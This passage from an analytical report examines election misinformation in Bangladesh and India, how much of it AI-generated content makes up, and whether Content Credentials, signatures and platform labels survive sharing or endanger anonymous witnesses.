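Indian fact-checkers had similar complaints during their election that year. Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024) describes a video edited from old footage with basic tools, in which Home Minister Amit Shah seemed to say that the ruling party would scrap a quota system for disadvantaged castes. Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking site Alt News told Context that people recognise an AI-resurrected leader as propaganda, but are more likely to believe a real video with a wrong caption. By then Meta had extended its warning labels to misleading posts made without AI, which partly met the sceptics' demand. Context still found many fact-checked videos on Facebook with the wrong label or none.

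### Bangladesh's 2026 election in 528 cases

*2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso, 2026), a study for Dismislab, gives a much more detailed count for Bangladesh's next election, on 12 February 2026. It uses the reports of nine fact-checking organisations from 11 December, when the authorities announced the election schedule, to 20 February. These organisations debunked 1,185 separate political falsehoods, of which 528 directly concerned the election, for example a candidate's eligibility, the voting or the results.

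About 12% of the 528 cases involved AI. Nearly seven in ten of those were videos, and about a quarter were images. The most common format overall was the *photocard*, a graphic in a news outlet's style that carries a headline or quotation. Photocards made up 54.5% of all 528 cases, videos 30.3%, other still images 9.3% and plain text posts 2.1%.

The number of cases rose steeply just before the vote:

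| Phase | Election falsehoods per day | Typical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before nominations (11–29 December) | Fewest of any phase | The election will be cancelled or postponed |
| Nominations (30 December – 21 January) | Just under 5 | A party leader's nomination has been cancelled |
| Campaign (22 January – 10 February) | 11–12 | Invented promises and surveys |
| Last 48 hours before voting | About 48 | Seized ballot papers, arrests, withdrawals |
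| Election day | 26 | Stolen ballot boxes, false exit polls |
| The following week | 5–6 | Rigged results, revenge attacks |

The last 48 hours before voting, when the law bans campaigning, accounted for 95 cases, or 18% of the total. Many used old material, such as a four-year-old video of an attack on a polling station in Cumilla. On election day, people shared footage of a security drill as proof that a man had run off with a ballot box.

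AI fakes also became more frequent in those two days, but no faster than other falsehoods. Raso counted 150 AI fakes among the 1,185 political cases (13%), and 11 of them date from the last 48 hours. The 95 election cases in that window were 88% of its political falsehoods, which implies a total of about 108, so AI fakes made up about 10%. Raso suggests that short allegations were quicker to produce than synthetic video. Few of these allegations can have been plain text posts, because the whole collection contained only about 11, but putting an allegation on a photocard is also quick.

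### The most that marking could reach

Suppose that every AI tool marked its output, every mark survived and every platform showed a label. The labels would reach

528 × 0.12 ≈ 63 falsehoods

and miss the other 465. Actual labelling is far from perfect. In a separate sample of AI videos from 21 Facebook pages, Abrar and Islam found a label on 40%. At that rate, labels would reach

63 × 0.40 ≈ 25 falsehoods,

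or about 5% of the 528. In the last 48 hours they would reach four or five of the 95.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what voters saw. The 40% comes from different videos, and platforms may label outright fakes more or less often. Fact-checked claims are not a random sample. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, see little of what people share in private chats, and count a claim once however many people saw it. They also miss some AI content. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), a study of American candidates, treats its results as measures of *detectable* AI content for this reason.

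The calculation also leaves out most AI-made opinion. The 21 pages that Abrar and Islam studied posted 576 AI videos in 15 days, about nine times the 63 AI election falsehoods in Raso's ten-week count. Many of the videos show invented voters, such as a shopkeeper who complains that BNP members eat at his shop without paying. Fact-checkers can't easily rate such opinions as false, but viewers would learn from an AI label that the voter doesn't exist, so labels may be more useful than the count of 63 suggests.

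Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) calls the same vote the country's first "AI-saturated election". Its evidence is a study of 72 AI fakes, close to Raso's 63. The two accounts differ mainly because Raso also counted falsehoods made without AI. In 28% of the 72 cases, forgers had used AI to edit a false quotation into a photocard, so some fakes belong in both categories.

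### What people forwarded on WhatsApp

Private chats are harder to study, but researchers in India have found ways to sample them. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), Garimella and Eckles collected images from thousands of public WhatsApp groups before the 2019 election and had journalists help label a sample. About 13% of the images were known misinformation, mostly pictures out of context, edited photos and memes. Deception with images was common on WhatsApp before generative AI was widely available. During the same election, voters could send suspicious material to a WhatsApp tipline. Over 40% of the images it received were newspaper pictures or other images of text, according to *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021).

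Kiran Garimella later looked specifically for AI content in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*. About 400 people from three villages donated their WhatsApp data, which covered more than 1,000 groups and a million items. He focused on just over 2,000 items from August to October 2023 that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times". A manual check found that fewer than a dozen, about half a percent, were made with AI. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station that people passed off as the new one in Ayodhya, and a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims.

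AI-generated content remained a small share the following spring. Garimella told Context that it made up "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen during the 2024 election. A fact-checking project on the same election found that 2% of the items it checked were AI-generated, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy (2024). The Forum thought India's many languages had acted as a barrier because generators handled regional accents and cultural details badly, though it noted that the tools were developing. An article for the World Economic Forum (2024) about India's deepfake tipline describes fewer full deepfakes than videos with a synthetic soundtrack. Because these videos combine cheapfake pictures with deepfake sound, a small change in definition would move them from one count to the other.

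These figures are out of date because they come from before generators became much cheaper and better, and the villages were not a representative sample. Garimella suggested that he found no AI-written text either because Hindi tools were still new or because nobody could recognise their output.

Nemani and Garimella analysed a much larger collection from the 2024 election in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*. The 5.5 million messages came from 3,127 donors in Uttar Pradesh and were gathered with a tool that Garimella had developed with Chauchard. The main results concern topics and the overlap with television news, not the share of AI-generated content. The paper also found that AI models were much less reliable at recognising misinformation than political content in general, so people would still have to do much of the work in a new count.

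Garimella's explanation for the low numbers may still hold after the numbers change. He argues that making content was never the hard part for India's ruling party, the BJP, which had spent over a decade building a network to produce posts and distribute them through WhatsApp. A cheaper generator would give a party more videos but no additional groups to send them to. Corrections also spread less easily than the posts. Garimella told Context that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times.

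### How fast AI's share is growing

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that their best figures are old. In India, *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) counted 219 AI fakes among the 1,067 fact-checks that the site BOOM published in 2025, up from 108 the year before. In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa recorded 159 AI cases in 2025, up from 39 in 2024 (Agência Brasil, *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025*, 2026).

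Counts for Bangladesh come from Raso's *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines* (2026) and Dismislab's *Bangladesh Misinformation Trends* (2026), and those for Europe from the European Digital Media Observatory, or EDMO (2026). They cover all topics, not just elections:

| Fact-checks | AI share in 2024 | AI share in 2025 | AI share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (BOOM) | 8.35% | 20.5% | – |
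| Brazil (Lupa) | 4.6% | 25% | – |
| Bangladesh (nine organisations) | – | 10% | 15% in January–March, 14% in April–June |
| Europe (EDMO) | – | 16% in December | 15% in a July report |

The share grew quickly until the end of 2025, but the two series that continue into 2026 show little further growth. Europe's figure reached a record in December, fell in May and then recovered by four points. EDMO attributes the recovery mainly to AI-made fan videos for the football World Cup. Half a year is too short to conclude that growth has stopped. None of these counts covers an African country, so the balance in Nigeria or Kenya could be quite different.

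AI's share of fact-checks can also rise because fact-checkers do less other work. Judging by its figures, Lupa's total number of checks fell by about a quarter, from roughly 850 to 640. Much of the new AI content also has little to do with elections. BOOM classed 78 of its 219 cases as "AI slop", such as a 120-foot snake at a religious festival. In Bihar's state election, nine of BOOM's 77 debunks (about 12%) concerned deepfakes of political leaders. That is the same share as in Bangladesh, although other kinds of AI content may have made the total AI share there higher.

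AI hasn't displaced old footage in Bangladesh so far. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share of falsehoods that involved no digital alteration rose from 62% to 80%, while the share that involved manual editing fell from 23% to 7%. After an election in West Bengal, for instance, people in Bangladesh shared a video of a mosque demolition in Pakistan as if it were from India. The "unaltered" group must also include some graphic cards, because cards made up 31% of second-quarter cases, while edited and AI-made content together made up only 21%.

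Even if AI's share of election falsehoods doubled to 24%, perfect marking of AI content would still miss about 401 of Raso's 528 cases. The sceptics' claim that most falsehoods lie outside these schemes would fail only if the share passed half.

### A few fakes with a large audience

A count treats every falsehood as equal, but one convincing fake could do more harm than a hundred feeble ones. If *a* is AI's share of falsehoods, and the average AI fake gets *r* times as many views as the average falsehood without AI, then

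AI's share of all views = *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.12, AI fakes would account for 29% of views if *r* were 3, and for half if *r* were about 7.3.

A difference of that size is possible. One AI-made "Hindu voter" endorsing Jamaat got more than 1.6 million views, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*. The newspaper also documented 220 pieces of disinformation from party-aligned accounts over one month, which Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026) breaks down by party. Apparent Jamaat supporters posted 96 of them, which drew about 91% of the likes, comments and shares, an average of over 12 times as many per post as the other groups got. This compares the material by who posted it, not by whether AI made it, so it supports Garimella's point about distribution at least as much as the worry about AI. Nobody seems to have measured *r* itself.

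A platform can deal with AI content more easily if a few accounts post most of it. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that 12.33% of a sample of election images on X were AI-generated, and that a tenth of the users who shared such images posted 80% of them. Facebook could likewise have reached all 576 Bangladeshi videos by reviewing 21 pages.

AI fakes can also take up a larger share of a fact-checker's time than of her cases, because a cloned voice, unlike old footage, has no original for her to find. If each AI case took four times as long as the others, the 12% of cases that involve AI would take up about 35% of her time.

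### Signatures and forged photocards

Labels on AI output would miss most forged photocards. But if news outlets signed every card they published, a missing signature might expose a forgery, no matter how the forger made it.

In principle, this could reach more election falsehoods than perfect AI marking. Raso's 54.5% comes to about 288 photocards, though not all of them copied a real outlet. *From election to Iran war* (Das, 2026) found that graphic cards carried 43% of all false claims in Bangladesh in the first quarter of 2026, and that cards with a real outlet's branding carried 23%. If the same proportion, just over half, held for the election cards, about 150 of them impersonated a real outlet, compared with 63 AI fakes. This estimate is rough, and the gap may be smaller. In the Dhaka Tribune's breakdown for the same election, fake photocards made up 21% of cases and AI content 16%.

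Signatures would help less with jokes that people mistake for news. Of the 332 fabricated quotations that fact-checkers debunked in the second quarter of 2026, at least 146 began on satire pages, according to Dismislab. If a joke card has the satire page's own branding, readers have no reason to expect an established outlet's signature on it, so the lack of one would not warn them.

BSS, Bangladesh's national news agency, describes a forgery that shows how a forger could get around a signature. The broadcaster DBC News had published a card with the headline "The government will not lift the ban on Awami League." A forger replaced the party's name with "Jamaat-Shibir". Even if DBC had signed the original, the forger could have edited a screenshot of it, and readers would have received an unsigned card. They might also receive the genuine card unsigned if someone had shared it as a screenshot.

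How much a missing signature reveals depends on *s*, the share of genuine cards that still have a valid signature when they reach the reader. Suppose that half of the cards she wonders about are forged, and that no forger can sign as the outlet. Then

P(forged, given no signature) = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − *s*)] = 1 / (2 − *s*)

If 95% of genuine cards keep their signatures, a missing signature raises the chance that a card is forged from 50% to 95%. If half keep them, the chance is 67%, and if 5% do, it is 51%. IPTC's survey suggests that signed pictures are rare on news sites, so a missing signature is currently almost no evidence of forgery. Many outlets would also have to take part. In 2025 the fact-checking group Rumor Scanner counted 744 falsehoods that impersonated 75 outlets, according to Prothom Alo's *Waves of fake photo cards impersonating news outlets ahead of elections*.

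Readers would also have to notice that the signature was missing. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice this on photocards, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Anyone with an internet connection can already look for a card on the outlet's own page. *From fake boycott claims to fake results* describes how Dismislab did this with a card in Jamuna TV's style that announced a BNP boycott on election day, and found no such card there. Yet at least seven political leaders and other prominent figures have cited fake photocards on talk shows, according to Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* (2026). They had more reason to check than most viewers, so if they didn't, ordinary readers are unlikely to look for a missing icon.

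Software could check cards for her. A platform could recognise Jamuna TV's logo on an unsigned card and compare the card with those the channel has published. Speed would matter, because Raso found in a day-by-day analysis that forged cards multiply almost immediately after a major political event. But a platform with a complete archive of each outlet's cards could make this comparison using fingerprints, without the outlets signing anything. On WhatsApp, the reader's phone would have to compare the cards, since the company can't see them.

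Newsrooms can also be fooled. Prothom Alo reports that two outlets published AI-generated pictures of the BNP leader Tarique Rahman's return to Bangladesh in December 2025. If those outlets had been signing their work, both pictures would have carried a valid signature from a real news organisation.

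## The case that these schemes endanger genuine witnesses

Unlike a newsroom, which wants its name on its pictures, someone who films soldiers beating a man at a checkpoint may badly want to stay anonymous. If her phone signs the video, the record could help the soldiers find her, but without a signature, viewers who have come to expect one may not believe her. WITNESS, which has trained people to film abuses for three decades, worries about both risks, although it helped develop the C2PA standard and still supports it.

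### How a credential could identify someone

WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in July 2026. About thirty experts reviewed its seven scenarios, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes several of them at length.

In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors abroad require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group. The file includes her name, although she never used AI.

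In another scenario, a more careful organisation documents war crimes and keeps its name off footage from the conflict zone, but signs its work openly in safer countries. Both sets of files carry the signature of the same tool, which few people in the region use. Anyone searching an index of published manifests could match the two sets and connect the footage to the organisation's field staff.

Phillips (2026), in *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, mentions others from the launch of the report, including a social media creator whom a government traces after she criticises it. Together, the scenarios and WITNESS's analysis describe four main sources of identifying data:

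- a name or account that software, a distributor or a law attaches to the file
- a caption or device identifier that the user adds without realising who can read it
- times, places and tool signatures that reveal little in one file but can map a photographer's movements over months
- the server log of a checking service, which can record a viewer's internet address, location and the time of the check.

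These stories are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often such exposure happens, but older kinds of metadata have already exposed people. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* cites a 2012 case in which location data in a magazine's photo revealed where the software entrepreneur John McAfee was hiding.

Security tests also support parts of the argument. In *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026) compared WITNESS's claims with tests by Golaszewski and colleagues, who had found that details such as software versions and the order of edits can link photos to one another even when a device uses a new certificate for each photo. They also found that a checking tool that runs on the user's own computer contacted a server every minute during a session. So even if the official site keeps its promise not to upload the file, somebody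 could still learn when an investigator is working and for how long.

McCollum sees one result that weakens this case. Signed files can stop validating within a year, which should limit how far back anyone can build a reliable profile. This offers only limited reassurance, because a manifest that fails validation may still be readable, and a police officer looking for a suspect doesn't need mathematical certainty.

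### Opting in and taking things out

C2PA's main answer is that nobody has to include sensitive information. Its harms assessment (C2PA, 2024) points out that using the standard is optional, and that since version 2.0 its own assertions can't contain explicit personal information. A person's name belongs in a separate identity assertion, which she can leave out. C2PA also recommends that apps show users the information they are about to record and ask for consent.

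A user can remove some details later by adding an *update manifest*, which changes the record but not the picture. C2PA gives the example of a creator who keeps a detailed manifest for her own archive and publishes a redacted one.

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* draws on interviews, the specifications and developers' public discussions. It confirms that these options exist but finds limits to them. Users can't redact every type of assertion, redacted information may remain accessible in some cases, and a product can override the standard's privacy guidance.

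The method for recovering lost manifests can also recover redacted information. If a watermark leads to an earlier manifest in an online repository, that copy may still contain the location the photographer removed. C2PA acknowledges this risk and says creators should be able to delete stored manifests and decide whether others may search for them. To do either, a photographer would have to know that the copy exists, and the repository would have to cooperate.

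Few dispute that the danger is real. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* rates the use of provenance data to target groups such as women's rights or LGBTQIA+ activists "high" on four of five scales. People disagree about whether optional protections are enough once somebody with power makes credentials compulsory. WITNESS points out that a government could, without any change to the standard, require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. WITNESS thinks the more likely problem in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand the privacy risks. C2PA's assessment recommends lobbying for laws that avoid such misuse, but a standards body has no power to block laws that allow it.

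### Proposed safeguards

WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency*, a response to the European Union's draft code for marking AI content, recommends that marks contain no personal information by default. Where some is strictly necessary, it says companies should collect as little as possible and protect it. It also recommends that control over the data stay with those who have rights in it. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026) states the same principle as protecting information about how content was made without revealing who made it.

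Labels on AI output can leave out the creator's identity with little loss, because a viewer can learn that a video is synthetic without learning who typed the prompt. *Provenance Without Surveillance* (Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, 2026), a talk by Meta staff, also distinguishes the privacy risks of wholly synthetic content from those of AI-assisted edits. Identity is harder to leave out of a genuine recording, because trust in a signed file depends on trust in the signer. A video from an unnamed person's phone is less persuasive than one from a known reporter.

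Cryptography may allow a compromise between proving where media came from and protecting the witness. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes a photographer who wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing which of its photographers she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, because a government could then compel it to. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes replacing a sensitive detail with a mathematical proof of a statement about it. In principle, a witness could prove that she filmed within 20 kilometres of a town without publishing the street.

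Neither method gives a photographer much anonymity when few people could have taken the picture. If the agency has two photographers in the province, proving that one of its photographers took the picture narrows the search to two people. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* also warns that careless practice inside a newsroom can disclose operational details about reporters in the field, and better cryptography would not prevent that.

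### Who has no credential to show

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials. It cost more than $9,000 at launch. Google's Pixel 10 offered signing on a phone for $799 in 2025, still far more than most people can afford in regions where many struggle to buy even a basic internet-enabled phone.

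C2PA replies that its specifications do not exclude older devices, but in June 2024 its guidance on a simpler fallback for them was still "to be developed". Even with such a fallback, an old phone without secure hardware would produce a weaker signature.

Even a witness who buys the right phone loses the manifest if the video passes through an app that deletes it. Small outlets also have the difficulty of getting a certificate that checking tools accept. C2PA concedes that niche and open-source tools may have trouble getting onto its trust list, that the cost of software may exclude some communities, and that pirated software can't use the standard. It also foresees that buyers may pay more for pictures with credentials, which would put freelancers without them at a disadvantage.

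Other people could sign their media but have good reason not to. The pressure to prove authenticity conflicts with the safeguards meant to protect them from surveillance.

Some invented numbers show how unsigned recordings could lose credibility even if nobody intends it. Suppose 1,100 clips are in circulation, of which 1,000 are genuine. Phones that can sign made 900 of the genuine clips, and 90% of those keep their signatures:

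| Clips | Signature present | Signature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from phones that sign | 810 | 90 |
| Genuine, from phones that can't sign | 0 | 100 |
| Forged | 0 | 100 |

Before anyone signed, about 9% of clips were forged (100 of 1,100), so a viewer had little reason to doubt any one of them. Now 34% of the unsigned clips are forged (100 of 290), and if apps stopped deleting signatures, the share would rise to 50% (100 of 200). As the scheme works better for everyone else, a witness with a cheap phone becomes much harder to believe, even though neither her behaviour nor the number of forgeries has changed.

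The World Privacy Forum likewise finds that missing credentials can lower trust in content, and Young and colleagues want research into displays and media literacy to stop people from discrediting genuine media because it lacks credentials. This harm is mostly still to come, since signed pictures are still rare. The danger of exposing witnesses, by contrast, is greatest while few people use the tools, because a rare signature is easier to trace.

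Castellanos and Santos argue that no new framework should put an extra burden of proof on the people least able to bear it. A platform could follow that advice by showing credentials when they are present and adding no label when they aren't, though viewers might still draw conclusions from their absence.

### Three disputed recordings

People can also dismiss a recording when no signature is at issue. WITNESS calls the denial of real footage a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. Three cases show how hard it can be to rebut such a denial.

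In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate called a video of his own public speech a deepfake. Experts in WITNESS's rapid response network confirmed that the video was authentic. But according to anlen and Wojciak, the experts found it difficult to give evidence for that conclusion because they had no forgery to point to.

In April 2023, the leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released two audio clips. In the first, a voice that sounded like the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, accused members of his own party of amassing an illicit fortune. In the second, the voice criticised his party and praised its rival. Thiagarajan said the clips were fabricated. The news site Rest of World had the same network examine them. The experts reached no firm conclusion about the first clip, which was short and noisy, but they judged the second, which was longer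 and clearer, to be authentic. They didn't establish who had made the recordings or what the speaker had said before and after.

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and was recovering abroad, and his government had told the public little about his condition. In his New Year's address, his face looked stiff and he hardly blinked, and some opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake. A week later, in January 2019, soldiers seized the state broadcaster, cited the address as a reason to doubt his fitness, and called for an uprising. The coup failed within hours. Forensic tests that the Washington Post reported in 2020 found no evidence of a deepfake, though they couldn't show how ill he had been. The effects of a stroke could explain his appearance.

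The term "liar's dividend" fits the Ghanaian case best, since a speaker knows whether he gave a speech. Many people in Gabon may have sincerely doubted the address, because their government's secrecy had made a forgery seem plausible.

### Why a clean examination leaves doubt

An examiner who finds one splice has shown that somebody altered the recording, but if she finds none, she still has to consider every method of forgery her tests might miss, including ones she has never seen.

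Suppose a forensic examiner begins with even odds that a clip is genuine, and her tests never flag genuine clips. On a good copy, where the tests might catch 90% of forgeries, a clean result raises the chance that the clip is genuine to 91% (0.5 / 0.55). On a copy that several phones have compressed, the tests might catch only half of forgeries, and a clean result would raise the chance to 67% (0.5 / 0.75). That leaves a one-in-three chance that the clip is forged, which a politician can easily exploit by suggesting that the forger was unusually skilled.

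Positive evidence, such as a second person's footage or the memories of people who heard a speech, is often more helpful. A leaked phone call usually has neither, so it is particularly easy to deny.

### Making real footage look fake

A person who wants to discredit a genuine recording can try to make it appear synthetic to a verification tool. Young and colleagues call this a *reversal attack*, a term that also covers making synthetic media appear authentic.

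An attacker can discredit a real image without breaking any cryptography. If someone uses an AI editor to change a patch of sky in a real photo of a beating, the editor may correctly record that AI altered the file. A platform then shows an AI label. Although the label is accurate about the tool used, many viewers will wrongly conclude that the beating never happened.

Young and colleagues suggest that checking sites show which parts of a picture were edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the picture before the edits. A viewer could then see that only the sky had changed. Young and colleagues also want platforms to let users explore the full manifest. These remedies are sensible for someone who visits a checking site, but they won't help a person who receives a screenshot of the AI label in a WhatsApp group.

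### Whether signing at capture would have helped

Advocates of credentials can answer the problem of denial by arguing that if the device signs a recording as it makes it, nobody has to prove afterwards that it is genuine. In two of the three cases, Gabon and Tamil Nadu, the recordings predate the first consumer camera with credentials. What would a signature have added if one had been available?

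Content provenance would have helped most in Ghana. A signed original from a secure phone in the crowd would have been strong evidence that nobody had later altered the candidate's face or words. But the person filming would have had to keep the original and let somebody examine it, and she might not have wanted a powerful politician to know who she was. A broadcaster's camera crew could have supplied the same evidence at less personal risk.

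A signature on the Tamil Nadu audio would have been much weaker evidence. It could show that a particular device recorded certain sounds at a certain time, but the sounds might have come from a loudspeaker playing a cloned voice. Someone who secretly records a minister has good reason to remove anything that identifies the device, and cutting the recording into a short clip would break the original signature.

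In Gabon, the presidency could have signed the address, but its signature would have added nothing, because the doubters already believed that the video came from the presidency and distrusted that source. A secure camera's signature would have been better evidence against AI synthesis, provided that people trusted whoever held the camera. It still wouldn't have shown whether the president was well enough to govern, and a live interview with independent journalists would have done more to answer that.

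## Whether marks survive sharing and reach the viewer

A signature on a genuine recording or a watermark on a fake can help viewers only if they learn it is there. Before a clip reaches them, it has usually been uploaded, and often downloaded and then forwarded several times. At any of these steps, an app can compress the file, delete its metadata, or read the metadata without showing viewers any of it.

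The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). It confirmed that the video's manifest named OpenAI as the issuer and disclosed the use of AI, then posted the video on eight platforms with their default settings. All eight deleted the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

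One clip can't show how often platforms fail, and not every platform had promised to label it. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. The mark can also be missing from the start. The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a manifest nor a visible watermark.

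The test also shows why labelling a clip and preserving its manifest are separate tasks. A platform can read a manifest at upload, show a label and then delete the manifest. Viewers on the platform see the label, but anyone who downloads the clip gets a file with no signed record. Young and colleagues warn that someone can then re-sign the stripped file with a false history.

### Test uploads on five platforms

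Indicator has run two larger tests of labelling on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In October 2025, it reported that the platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI-made posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved since October. The same picture could also be labelled or left unlabelled depending on the device used to upload it.

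Much of the failure came from mismatched formats. Google and OpenAI disclose AI use inside a C2PA manifest, but they follow different versions of the standard. Meta AI instead puts a tag called Digital Source Type in the photo's ordinary metadata. IPTC (2026), which maintains that tag, worked out from the audit what the platforms seemed to read:

- LinkedIn read manifests but not the tag, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta.
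- Pinterest read the tag and OpenAI's simpler manifests, but not Google's more complex ones.
- Instagram read the tag but not manifests.

LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore missed different companies' files, although they got the same score. A platform that matched LinkedIn at reading manifests and Pinterest at reading tags would have labelled nearly every test file using existing technology. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the disclosure in both the manifest and the tags.

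Instagram labeled only 15 of the 105 images. If each company's tools made a third of them, Instagram failed to label at least 20 of the 35 made with Meta's own tools.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases the mark survives the upload, but the platform doesn't show it to viewers. Both audits came before the Californian and European rules of August 2026, so platforms may label more now.

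### Campaign videos in Bangladesh and India

The test files were an easy case, because Indicator chose generators from three large companies and knew that every file was synthetic. Abrar and Islam looked at AI videos that Bangladeshi campaign pages posted in the first half of January 2026. They found that 60% of 576 videos on Facebook, 94.48% of 181 on YouTube, and all 50 on TikTok had no label.

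| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled among Bangladeshi campaign videos, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | About half | 5.5% of 181 videos |
| TikTok | About a third | None of 50 videos |
| Instagram | 14% of 105 images | Not studied |
| Facebook | Not tested | 40% of 576 videos |

YouTube may well enforce its rules less in Bangladesh, but the ninefold difference in the first row can't establish that, because the videos may have reached YouTube without metadata. Abrar and Islam noticed that the scene in two of the videos changed every eight seconds, which suggests that the makers had joined short AI clips in an editing program. Many such programs delete metadata. The makers may also have used generators that never add any.

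Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose YouTube labels half of the files that arrive with their metadata intact. If 60% of campaign videos came from tools that add metadata, and a quarter of those kept it through editing, YouTube would label

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 7.5%

of the campaign videos, with the same software that labels half of the test files.

The way the researchers found the videos could also bias the result in either direction. They had to recognise each video as AI-made, which is easier when it has a label, so the 40% for Facebook may be too high. They could have missed very realistic fakes. The 50 TikTok videos came from just two accounts, whose owners may never have ticked the disclosure box.

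That box may matter more than any automatic check. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* studied TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content and found that 55% of the AI content had no label, and that TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38%. Most of the labels must therefore have come from the creators, but only 10% of creators labelled their content consistently. Someone running a campaign page who wants viewers to believe its invented voters are real has little reason to label the content.

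The Bangladeshi figures show that hundreds of AI campaign videos reached the public without a warning, whoever was at fault. The 40% figure also overstates how often viewers saw a label. Abrar and Islam found that Facebook's "AI info" label appeared in the main app but disappeared when they opened the same video in Facebook Lite or on a computer. If half of all views were in Facebook Lite or on computers, only about 20% of views would have included a label, assuming that labelled and unlabelled videos were equally popular. Researchers found a similar gap in TikTok Lite in 2024, so people with cheap phones have now missed AI labels on two of the largest platforms.

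In India, The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) identified 19 AI videos about four state elections between January and April, none of them labelled. The ruling BJP, the Congress party and the DMK, a Tamil party, posted some of them from official accounts. One showed the BJP's chief minister of Assam shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. The BJP deleted it after an outcry.

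Nineteen videos from a keyword search can't establish a rate of compliance, and some of them predate India's labelling duty, which began on 20 February. The official posts are still informative, because a party's own account is about the easiest place to enforce a label and the election commission had told parties to use one.

Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes the AI-made misinformation in its sample as largely unlabelled, with about 34 million views, more than two-thirds of them on TikTok. Weak labelling is therefore not limited to poorer countries, but their newsrooms have fewer people to make up for it.

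Some labeling gaps are deliberate. Meta may require users to disclose realistic video and audio made or altered with AI, but not still images, which get a label only if Meta's systems detect AI. Someone who posts an AI-forged photocard on Facebook therefore doesn't have to disclose that they used AI.

### From the platform to a private chat

A platform's label is part of its app, not of the video. When a viewer saves the video and sends it to her family on WhatsApp, the label isn't sent with it, and the platform has probably already deleted the manifest. Any warning her family gets has to come from a watermark or from WhatsApp.

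There seems to be no published controlled test of how WhatsApp private chats affect Content Credentials or a modern watermark such as SynthID. This is surprising, given that governments have written laws on the subject. The available evidence is indirect and at first seems contradictory.

SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials*, a software company's guide, lists WhatsApp among the services that strip manifests, along with Facebook, Instagram and X. It doesn't describe a test, and it advises readers to run their own because results can vary with the file format and the type of upload. Adobe's *C2PA metadata*, a manual for marketing software, says that an image arrives with its manifest intact when a company sends it in a WhatsApp message through a template in its Meta business account. Both sources could be right, because an ordinary user's photo may take a different route.

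Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020) is a guide for people who collect evidence of human rights abuses. It says that photos sent on WhatsApp from the phone's gallery lose most of their metadata, while photos sent as document attachments keep it. The guide concerns camera data such as time and location, but a C2PA manifest is also inside the file, so a document attachment should preserve it too if WhatsApp still works this way.

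Even if WhatsApp kept a photo's manifest, the photo would no longer match the hash in the manifest after compression, unless the app signed a new manifest that recorded the change.

| How the file travels on WhatsApp | Likely effect on Content Credentials | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| As a photo from the gallery | Lost, or no longer valid | Guide from 2020 on camera metadata; untested claim about manifests |
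| As a document attachment | Probably intact | Guide from 2020 on camera metadata |
| As an image in a business message | Intact | Adobe's manual |
| As a new voice note that records another device | Lost, because the app creates a new file | Follows from how recording works |

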